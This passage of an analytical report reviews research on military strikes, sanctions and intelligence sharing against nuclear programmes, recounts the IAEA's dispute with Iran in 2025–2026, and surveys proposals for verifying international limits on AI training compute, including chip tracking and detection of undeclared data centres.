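Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann looked beyond these two raids in "Attacking the Atom" (2011). Their cases run from Allied attacks on heavy-water production in German-occupied Norway to the strike on Syria, and include several wartime attacks that other scholars had overlooked. For each attack, they compared what happened to the programme with what would probably have happened otherwise. They found that attacks could delay a programme but often had little effect on it.

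The cases suggest some reasons. Germany was a long way from a bomb when the Allies attacked its heavy-water supply, so there was little progress to delay. In 1991 American aircraft hit Tuwaitha but missed equipment that inspectors later found. A strike does the most damage when a programme depends on one large, hard-to-replace building whose location the attacker knows. Governments that saw Osirak bombed had good reason to avoid building such a target, and Iran put its Fordow plant inside a mountain.

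"Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010), an earlier article by the same two scholars, statistically analysed pairs of countries from 1941 to 2000. It found that a government was more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged, and if the other country was highly autocratic.

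This makes the results of strikes harder to interpret. If governments mostly bomb their bitterest enemies, the targets are the countries with the strongest reasons to rebuild, so strikes will look less effective than they would be against an average country. But attackers also choose targets they think they can destroy, which makes strikes look more effective than they would be against a dispersed or buried programme. We don't know which bias is larger.

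### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

In "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014), Nicholas Miller used data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions. He found that sanctions rarely stopped a weapons programme once it was under way. But from the late 1970s, countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection became less likely to start one.

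Miller chose that dividing line because Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that cut off American aid to countries acquiring enrichment or reprocessing technology under certain conditions. The laws made the threat of American punishment credible, where governments could reasonably have doubted it before. After that, governments with a lot to lose from sanctions mostly didn't seek nuclear weapons. Those that did had less to lose, so they were also the least likely to give in to sanctions.

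Some invented numbers show how this can hide a policy's success. Suppose that 40 governments would start a weapons programme if nobody threatened sanctions.

| | Depend on the United States | Do not depend on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would start without a threat | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Deterred by the threat | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Start anyway and face sanctions | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Stop because of the sanctions | 1 | 1 | 2 |

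The sanctions policy as a whole has prevented or stopped 29 of 40 programmes (73 per cent), although sanctions succeeded in only 2 of the 13 cases where the United States imposed them (15 per cent). Counting only those 13 cases creates a selection problem, because it leaves out the governments that the threat of sanctions deterred.

A supporter of sanctions could also misuse this reasoning. If the 27 governments had never wanted a bomb, the observer would see the same 13 sanctioned programmes and two successes, and the supporter could still claim that the threat of sanctions had deterred all 27. To tell the two situations apart, we need to know what these governments would have done without the threat. Miller investigates this by comparing more and less dependent countries, before and after the threat became credible.

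He also examines South Korea and Taiwan, which both began weapons programmes while depending on American protection. In 1975 and 1976 the United States warned South Korea that buying a French reprocessing plant would endanger American financing for a power reactor and the wider relationship. South Korea cancelled the purchase. This is better evidence of a threat working than the absence of a programme would be, because the documents show what South Korea's leaders were trying to buy and what changed their minds.

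The threat lost credibility in Pakistan's case. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, then waived the sanctions in 1981 because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and Pakistan kept enriching. In the deterrence calculation based on Iklé's argument, that competing interest had lowered r, the probability of a response.

The main doubt about Miller's result is that countries dependent on the United States are often its allies, and an ally under American protection may not need a bomb. Protection could therefore explain restraint that looks like fear of sanctions. The comparison over time partly answers this doubt, because South Korea and Taiwan already had American protection when they started programmes before the late 1970s. But around the same time, many countries joined the NPT and the main nuclear exporters agreed to restrict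 sales of sensitive technology, which could also explain the change. Miller's statistical controls reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

If he is right, sanctions on a country like North Korea can be worth keeping even when they have no visible effect there, because they show other governments with more trade to lose that the threat of sanctions is real. Such sanctions are hard to defend in public, since ordinary people in the sanctioned country suffer much of the harm, while the benefit is that other governments don't start nuclear programmes.

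### Why governments keep intelligence from inspectors

Israel and the United States both knew about the Syrian reactor for months without telling the IAEA. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study this kind of silence in "The Disclosure Dilemma" (2019). A government that reveals what it knows about a violation may also reveal how it found out, and lose an agent or a tapped telephone line. They argue that an international agency can reduce this problem if it can use secret information without spreading it. They examined data on intelligence given to the IAEA and surveyed proliferation cases. After the agency improved its protection of secrets, they found, governments shared more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities then fell.

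Syria fits this explanation only partly. The IAEA had been handling intelligence from governments since the early 1990s, and better protection of that intelligence would not have addressed Israel's main worry, that Syria would stall inspectors until the reactor was running. After the strike, American officials said they had kept quiet because publicity might have pushed Assad to retaliate.

In "The Spotlight's Harsh Glare" (2018), Carnegie and Carson give another reason for silence. News of a violation can convince other governments that cheating is common and lead them to cheat too. A government that wants a treaty to survive may therefore prefer to deal with the violator privately or do nothing.

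ElBaradei told the Board in 2008 that the late information and the bombing had "severely hampered" the IAEA's work. If inspectors had arrived in summer 2007, they could have asked to see the reactor building while it was still standing. The reactor was so close to completion that they would also have had good reason to ask where its fuel was. Syria might well have refused them entry, but the Board could then have judged that refusal while the evidence still existed.

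### Too few cases

By most counts, between 15 and 20 countries have seriously pursued nuclear weapons. Statistical studies get thousands of observations by counting each country separately in each year, but Iraq in 1985 and Iraq in 1986 are not independent tests. Several of the attacks in the research on strikes were also on Iraq, which Iran, Israel and the United States all bombed.

Only two peacetime air raids before 2025 destroyed a reactor, one at Osirak and one in Syria. Even if both count as successes, a method that works only 22 per cent of the time would succeed twice in a row about one time in twenty. The American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025 add another case, but they were against enrichment plants, which operators can rebuild in smaller and more scattered buildings than a reactor needs.

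Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan warned in "The Perils of Predicting Proliferation" (2009) that scholars also disagree about which countries had weapons programmes and when they began. With so few cases, reclassifying one country can change a study's result. Until 2026, anyone who listed Syria as having pursued a bomb had to rely largely on a destroyed building and on American analysts who doubted that there was a weapons programme. Now, 19 years after the strike, the fuel rods and the planned reprocessing site have made that classification much more certain.

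## Iran: bombing, restored sanctions and lost inspections, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran non-compliant for the second time, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Until then, the agency's inspectors had visited Iran's facilities almost daily. By November 2026 Iran was admitting them only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, and they could not say where its most highly enriched uranium was or how much of it still existed.

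### The finding of June 2025

On 31 May 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, delivered the comprehensive report on Iran that the Board had requested in November 2024. Most of it concerned past work. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places that had been part of a secret, organised programme that ran until the early 2000s. At one of them, Turquzabad, Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018, and the agency does not know where it went afterwards. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls the report clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations, but notes that the IAEA found no sign of a current secret programme.

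The Board made its finding by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote, according to the German broadcaster DW. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), bases the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. As in 2005, it delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council. The resolution supported the talks then under way between the United States and Iran.

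Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Modified Code 3.1 required earlier notice, but Iran had stopped applying that rule in 2021. The IAEA asked to see the plant immediately, and Iran agreed. The bombing started before inspectors could visit, and they have never seen the plant.

### The strikes and the inspectors' departure

Israel attacked nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, according to UN News (2025). The president approved the law a week later, and Iran then restricted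 the inspectors' return.

Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. To resume inspections, he proposed that Iran report on its enriched uranium and update the design information for the bombed plants, after which the two sides would agree on how inspectors could visit the plants safely. On 9 September he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for all declared facilities. By mid-November inspectors had visited seven of the 13 facilities that the strikes had not hit, but none of the bombed ones.

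### Snapback and its validity

Meanwhile, France, Germany and Britain had triggered snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, by notifying the Security Council on 28 August that Iran was not meeting its commitments. The procedure was due to expire seven weeks later. They had offered to extend that deadline if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

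On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without the reversed veto that snapback gave the Western powers. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months failed a week later by the same margin. The six old resolutions returned on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would stay in the NPT, but Iran also said it would suspend the Cairo agreement.

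Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. They argue that the Europeans never completed the JCPOA dispute procedure they began in 2020. They also argue that the Europeans lost the right to use snapback by failing to deliver the economic benefits the agreement promised and by keeping some sanctions they were due to lift in 2023. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, along with the Council's old demands on Iran.

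The Western governments call the restored resolutions "a clear, legal and operational reality" in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The wording of Resolution 2231 supports them, because it lets a participant start the 30-day period by reporting what it *believes* to be significant non-performance, and the Europeans, unlike the United States in 2020, were still participants. The procedural objection has some force, because the JCPOA calls for the complaining government to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure. The argument about European conduct seems legally weaker, since the resolution doesn't require the complaining government to have kept its own promises. It is easier to sympathise with as a complaint about fairness, because Iran had kept to the agreement for a year after the United States left.

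As its designers intended, Russia and China could not stop snapback, even though both are permanent members of the Security Council. But each government still has to enforce the sanctions at its own ports and banks, and Russia and China say there are no sanctions to enforce.

### A second war and a referral

The Board passed another resolution on Iran on 20 November 2025, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Board told Iran to provide precise information about its nuclear material "without delay" and asked Grossi to report every quarter. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day, but still admitted inspectors to more of the undamaged sites over the winter. By late February, inspectors had visited every undamaged site except a power station that was in early construction and contained no nuclear material.

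Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and technical discussions were due to follow in Vienna the next week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA again stopped inspecting. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant. France, Germany and Britain told the Board in March that they had taken no part in the strikes.

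The most intense fighting ended in April. On 10 June the Board adopted a third resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), in which it regretted that Iran had done nothing to correct its non-compliance. In the resolution the Board only "recalls" the non-compliance finding of June 2025, although the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates that finding to the June 2026 meeting.

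A week later Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a condensed Persian version of an IAEA report that includes its terms. Under a final agreement, Iran's enriched uranium could be diluted inside the country while the IAEA watched. Diluting all the 60 per cent material to the JCPOA's limit of 3.67 per cent would take about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium. Making enough material for one bomb from the diluted uranium would take about 1,500 separative work units, compared with 60 if it had not been diluted.

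The two sides soon disagreed about inspections. Grossi indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they would do so only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over.

On 9 September 2026, the same day it closed Syria's case, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

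| Board vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Non-compliance finding |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demand for information, quarterly reports |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Finding recalled, access demanded |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Referral to the Security Council |

Some Board members change each autumn, but the same 35 governments held seats for the last three votes. Support therefore grew because some of them changed their votes as Iran continued to refuse access. Russia, China and Niger voted against all three resolutions.

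The referral came almost 15 months after the finding, compared with just over four months in 2005 and 2006. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the resolution's sponsors said the Board had repeatedly delayed the report to give Iran time to change course, and that its patience had not improved Iran's cooperation. Two wars in that period also made cooperation less likely.

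The referral had less effect than the one in 2006 because the Council's sanctions had already returned through snapback a year earlier, and Russia and China could veto any new ones. Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access when he briefed the Council on 27 October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran had threatened to retaliate for the referral, but it let inspectors into Bushehr in September and October.

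IAEA inspectors inspected only Bushehr in the three months before the agency's Board met in November, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites unless it first condemned the strikes, according to the news agency JNS.

### How much uranium is unverified

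The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stock is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Its report of 4 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, lists the amounts held as uranium hexafluoride, the form that centrifuges use. The table converts these amounts into significant quantities. The results are upper limits, because the IAEA gives only the highest enrichment level in each category.

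| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20 per cent | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

For the top row, the calculation is 440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6. The last two rows use 75 kg instead of 25 kg because the uranium is less enriched. The material in the top row would not quite supply ten bombs, because some uranium-235 would remain in the waste when operators enriched it further. If the waste contained 20 per cent uranium-235, the 440.9 kg would supply about nine significant quantities at 90 per cent.

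Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 per cent uranium, and the IAEA estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. The agency believes more than 200 kg, or nearly five significant quantities, remains at one site. According to ThePrint, diplomats told Reuters that Iran had stored much of its most enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan, and that the tunnels seemed to have escaped destruction in June 2025. Satellite images have shown vehicles regularly coming and going at the tunnel entrance, but not what they carried.

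### How continuity of knowledge is lost

When inspectors cannot return to check their seals and cameras, their last measurement, though accurate when made, becomes less and less useful as a guide to where the uranium is now.

According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, and it told Iran at the end of July 2025 that this check was overdue. The check was 16 months overdue when the Board met in November 2026.

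The agency knows even less about Iran's centrifuges, because it has had no access to the workshops since 2021. It also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, whether it works, or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says the plant was attacked, but inspectors cannot confirm this without knowing which building to check.

### What rebuilding it would take

Iran would have to start by reporting what uranium it has, where it is, and what happened to the rest. The IAEA has been asking for this since summer 2025. Inspectors would then visit the stores to check the report. Cylinders that survived would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors can look at the seals, weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment through the steel wall with a radiation detector, and take samples.

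Uranium that Iran said the bombing had destroyed would be much harder to account for. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air, so the contents of a broken cylinder could now be a residue spread through a collapsed hall. Suppose inspectors measured 400 kg of the 60 per cent uranium, and Iran said the strikes had destroyed the other 40.9 kg. The missing uranium would contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost a significant quantity. Sampling the rubble could show that some uranium had been there, but probably not how much. Iran could therefore attribute missing uranium to the bombing, perhaps truthfully, and inspectors might never be able to disprove it.

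To count the centrifuges, the IAEA would need records of centrifuge production and material purchases since 2021, and would have to match them against the machines and wreckage it could find. Even a complete account of declared material would not rule out a hidden plant. The IAEA says it needs the Additional Protocol to do that.

### Who should act first

The Western governments argue that safeguards are a legal duty and that Iran cannot wait for better conditions to comply. They note that the IAEA sees no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites. Governments often threaten a country because they suspect it has a nuclear programme, so a rule that let threatened countries suspend inspections would help the ones that most needed inspecting.

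Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, responded to the November 2026 criticism by saying that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran had admitted inspectors until the bombing. It says that safe access to the damaged sites is physically impossible, and that normal inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks. Grossi himself told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He also cited resolutions by IAEA member states that describe armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of international law.

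Iran also has reason to worry about what inspectors would reveal. In November 2025 the Board, which includes the United States, asked for reports that included the locations of Iran's uranium. A year later the US State Department was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran said the offer could turn inspectors into spies. Grossi promised to protect confidential information, but he cannot stop Board members from reading the reports they requested.

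These arguments do not apply to everything Iran has refused. Iran admitted inspectors to most of the undamaged sites before February 2026, but it has since kept them out of places such as the Tehran research reactor, which the 2025 strikes did not hit. It could also provide some of the overdue information without opening a bombed tunnel. Iran could have given notice of withdrawal from the NPT if it thought its supreme interests were in danger, but it has chosen to remain a member, so its obligations continue.

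Iran also accuses its enemies of using the IAEA's findings as pretexts for war. The findings probably did not cause the attacks, though they may have made them easier to justify. Israel did attack the day after the June 2025 finding, and the second war began the day after the IAEA issued its report of 27 February 2026. But Israel's prime minister said he had ordered preparations for the first attack in late 2024, and the February report was routine, due before the Board's March meeting. The IAEA still has a problem whatever the attackers' motives were, because other governments may now expect cooperation with inspectors to supply evidence against them.

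In November 2026 Iran, Russia and China set conditions for a full return of inspectors, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*, a report by Al-Manar, a Lebanese outlet aligned with Iran. The attacks and threats would have to stop, and Iran would need credible assurances that they would not resume. It is hard to see who could give such assurances. An American president cannot bind the next one, as Iran learned in 2018, and Israel makes its own decisions.

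Russia and China also said the September referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. The legal objection is weak, because the Board had found Iran non-compliant and under the IAEA's Statute it "shall" report non-compliance. That duty does not depend on whether snapback was valid. Iran has also argued that the Board settled the old questions in 2015. Grossi answered in October 2026 that the recent resolutions concern possible undeclared material the agency has identified since 2015.

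Iran's political complaint is more persuasive. The United States bombed the facilities and then sponsored resolutions criticising Iran for not opening them. Iran called this "whitewashing military aggression", according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Osirak in 1981, but one of the attackers in 2025, the United States, could veto any similar resolution.

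Grossi has suggested starting with smaller steps. In October he told the Council that a revised Cairo agreement could help with practical problems at the bombed sites, and in his November report he encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". This seems more promising than either side's opening position, because inspectors could begin with the undamaged sites while governments argued about the others. But Iran and the IAEA were already doing this in early February 2026, and it did not prevent the second war.

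### Did the strikes delay a weapon?

In March 2025 US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The strikes could therefore delay mainly Iran's ability to build one if its leaders decided to.

The following summer's estimates of the delay varied widely. A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put it at a few months. The CIA's director said rebuilding would take years, and a Pentagon spokesman later suggested up to two years. All three estimates came from the US government, which had just carried out some of the strikes. Outside that government, Grossi thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the attacks had effectively destroyed the enrichment programme, but warned that Iran could still use the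 surviving uranium and any centrifuges it had not yet installed to make weapons.

These estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks. Rebuilding an industry with thousands of centrifuges could take years, but Iran could build a small plant to enrich its existing 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade much more quickly. By the formula used for the JCPOA's limits, 1,000 first-generation centrifuges could make one bomb's worth from that uranium in about 25 days, and Iran had far more than that in 2013. Iran would still have to convert the product into metal and build the rest of the weapon. Israel's killing of more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 may have made that harder.

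The strikes interrupted a rapid build-up. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had grown from about 182 kg in late 2024 to 440.9 kg by mid-June 2025, or roughly 35 kg a month. At that rate Iran would have added about 600 kg by November 2026, enough for another 14 significant quantities. It probably has not, because the plants that made the material are wrecked. But Iran already had enough for several bombs, and an extra 600 kg matters much less than the first 50 kg to a government that wants its first bomb.

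Before the bombing, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in a week or two, but inspectors were in its plants almost daily and would probably have noticed. It may now need longer, but other governments would have to rely on their own intelligence services to detect such an effort. Those services have penetrated Iran's programme deeply, although they missed most of Iraq's programme before 1991.

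The 1991 ceasefire required Iraq to admit inspectors. So far, the fighting in Iran has ended without any such requirement, so nobody outside Iran has been able to check what survived the bombing.

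## AI compute agreements: what could be detected, and how long others would have to respond

No agreement between states limits AI compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, so no government has had to respond to a breach of one. Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might check compliance with such an agreement, but they have done less work on whether a warning would come early enough to be useful. A secret AI project could move faster than the governments trying to stop it, as North Korea did when it unloaded its reactor fuel in 1994.

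### Talks, but no limits

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The two sides were due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' official texts provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents (quoted in ChinaTechNews 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The presidents' summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

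On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with this agreement (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

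Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. For now, the United States is trying to limit China's compute, and neither country has agreed to limit its own.

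### Why proposals count chips

Developers train the most advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months in data centres. A limit on training runs of that size would affect a few companies and governments, but not ordinary computer users. The chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

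Governments are worried about what a model can do, and compute is only a rough guide to that. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would ideally have governments approve the safety case for each new model, but they use a limit on training compute instead because AI safety is still too poorly understood for such approvals. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so any fixed limit allows more capable models over time.

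Proposals also differ on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them, four of which specify a ceiling for a single training run. Those ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations, a thousandfold difference. AI compute has no equivalent to the agreed "significant quantity" of nuclear material that nuclear inspectors use, which depends mostly on physics.

### Checking what states declare

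*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two problems. Inspectors must confirm that a country uses its declared chips as it says, and that it has no large undeclared collection of chips. The paper proposes six layers of checks, following interviews with 18 experts.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a log of its work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
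| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters help estimate total computing, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
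| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own spies and intercepts | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues intend each of the six layers, once complete, to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88 per cent. The layers are probably less independent than that, because an engineer who is too loyal or too frightened to report a violation will probably also lie about it in an interview.

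Baker and colleagues also expect a determined government to be able to get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner. Under the same invented figure, they would together expose a violation 66 per cent of the time.

Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement and do not cover enforcement. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because secret sites may be hard to find and developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. A country would first declare its chips. Inspectors would then count them and install cameras to show that none left. Nuclear inspectors use the same method to maintain continuity of knowledge. Later chips could confirm their own location by replying to servers in known places. Light travels about 300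 km in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server's request, the chip must be within 300 km of the server.

Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting" to check what the chips at a known site are doing. The operator records what each chip did, and inspectors verify samples of the record, for example by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

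The share of a site's chip time that inspectors must verify depends on the limit set for training runs. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. A run of 10^25 operations would then take about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to verify just over half of them to rule out such a run. With a limit of 10^24 operations, they would have to verify 95 per cent, or 99.6 per cent to rule out a run spread over a whole year. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large plants.

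Another option is to make large training runs impractical at the site. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that only answer users' questions in text need to exchange much less. Inspectors could let small groups of chips communicate freely but restrict the connections between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but would not have to see any code.

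### What each kind of evidence would show

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them exactly. If a country declared a million chips and secretly removed 10,000, inspectors who asked to see about 230 chosen at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, according to the formula nuclear inspectors use for containers. But a single missing chip would be an anomaly, since it might have failed and been scrapped. A decision-maker would need to know how many others were missing and whether the operator had records of their disposal.

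An undeclared data centre is much stronger evidence of a breach if the agreement requires countries to declare all large sites. Governments could act on the failure to declare it without proving what the chips had been used for, just as the IAEA Board acted on Syria's failure to declare its reactor. They would still not know whether the site had trained a dangerous model or only run an undeclared commercial service.

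Prohibited work at a declared site would probably be the most urgent finding, because the training might be days from completion. The evidence could be a re-run that does not match the operator's declared results, power use that the declared work cannot explain, or an employee's testimony. This evidence would also be the hardest to show other governments, because the records might contain the accused country's commercial or military secrets. The accused government could offer an innocent explanation, such as a software fault, and inspectors would have to test it while the chips kept running.

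### Finding an undeclared data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory concluded that searchers could find most sites with the computing capacity of 10,000 or more H100 chips (10,000 H100-equivalents) if nobody was hiding them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW of power and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building in satellite images. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and electricity records become less useful because there are many more candidates to check. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

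Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on one public analysis of satellite images, by Joshua Clymer. His program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence of a detection limit at 10 MW, because a method that found one small site in three would still miss four in a row about one time in five. Intelligence agencies may well do better, since they can combine images with other sources.

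Deliberate concealment would make sites harder to find. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Sales records provide a looser check. The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work might reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million, which would set a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden site.

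Whether a 10,000-chip site matters depends on the agreement's limit. The table uses the same H100 assumptions as before.

| Limit on a training run | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^27 operations | 8 years | 9–10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, in a summary of their paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, that governments could enforce a pause as long as a prohibited run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That condition seems to hold today with a limit of 10^27 operations. A violator would need a large site for most of a year, and others would have months to notice it. With a limit of 10^24, a site too small to find reliably could complete a prohibited run before anyone had time to react. An agreement with the lower limit would have to rely on stopping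 chips from reaching undeclared sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips and monitoring known sites to lose less effectiveness than searching as the compute limit falls. They analyze violations only up to the point of detection and list the response as an open question.

### A response window that shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long that response could take. In the model, two countries agree to pause the development of more capable AI when one is six months ahead of the other. The follower secretly resumes work, and the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it.

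The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader's published or leaked work, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* the gap and *δ* the share closed each month, a simplified version of the model gives the catch-up time as

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose learning from the leader closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month and is at first 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research. The follower then takes 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows.

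During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore begins with twice the research speed. Doubling *a* in the formula shortens the catch-up time to about 8 months, and doubling it again shortens it to about 5. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

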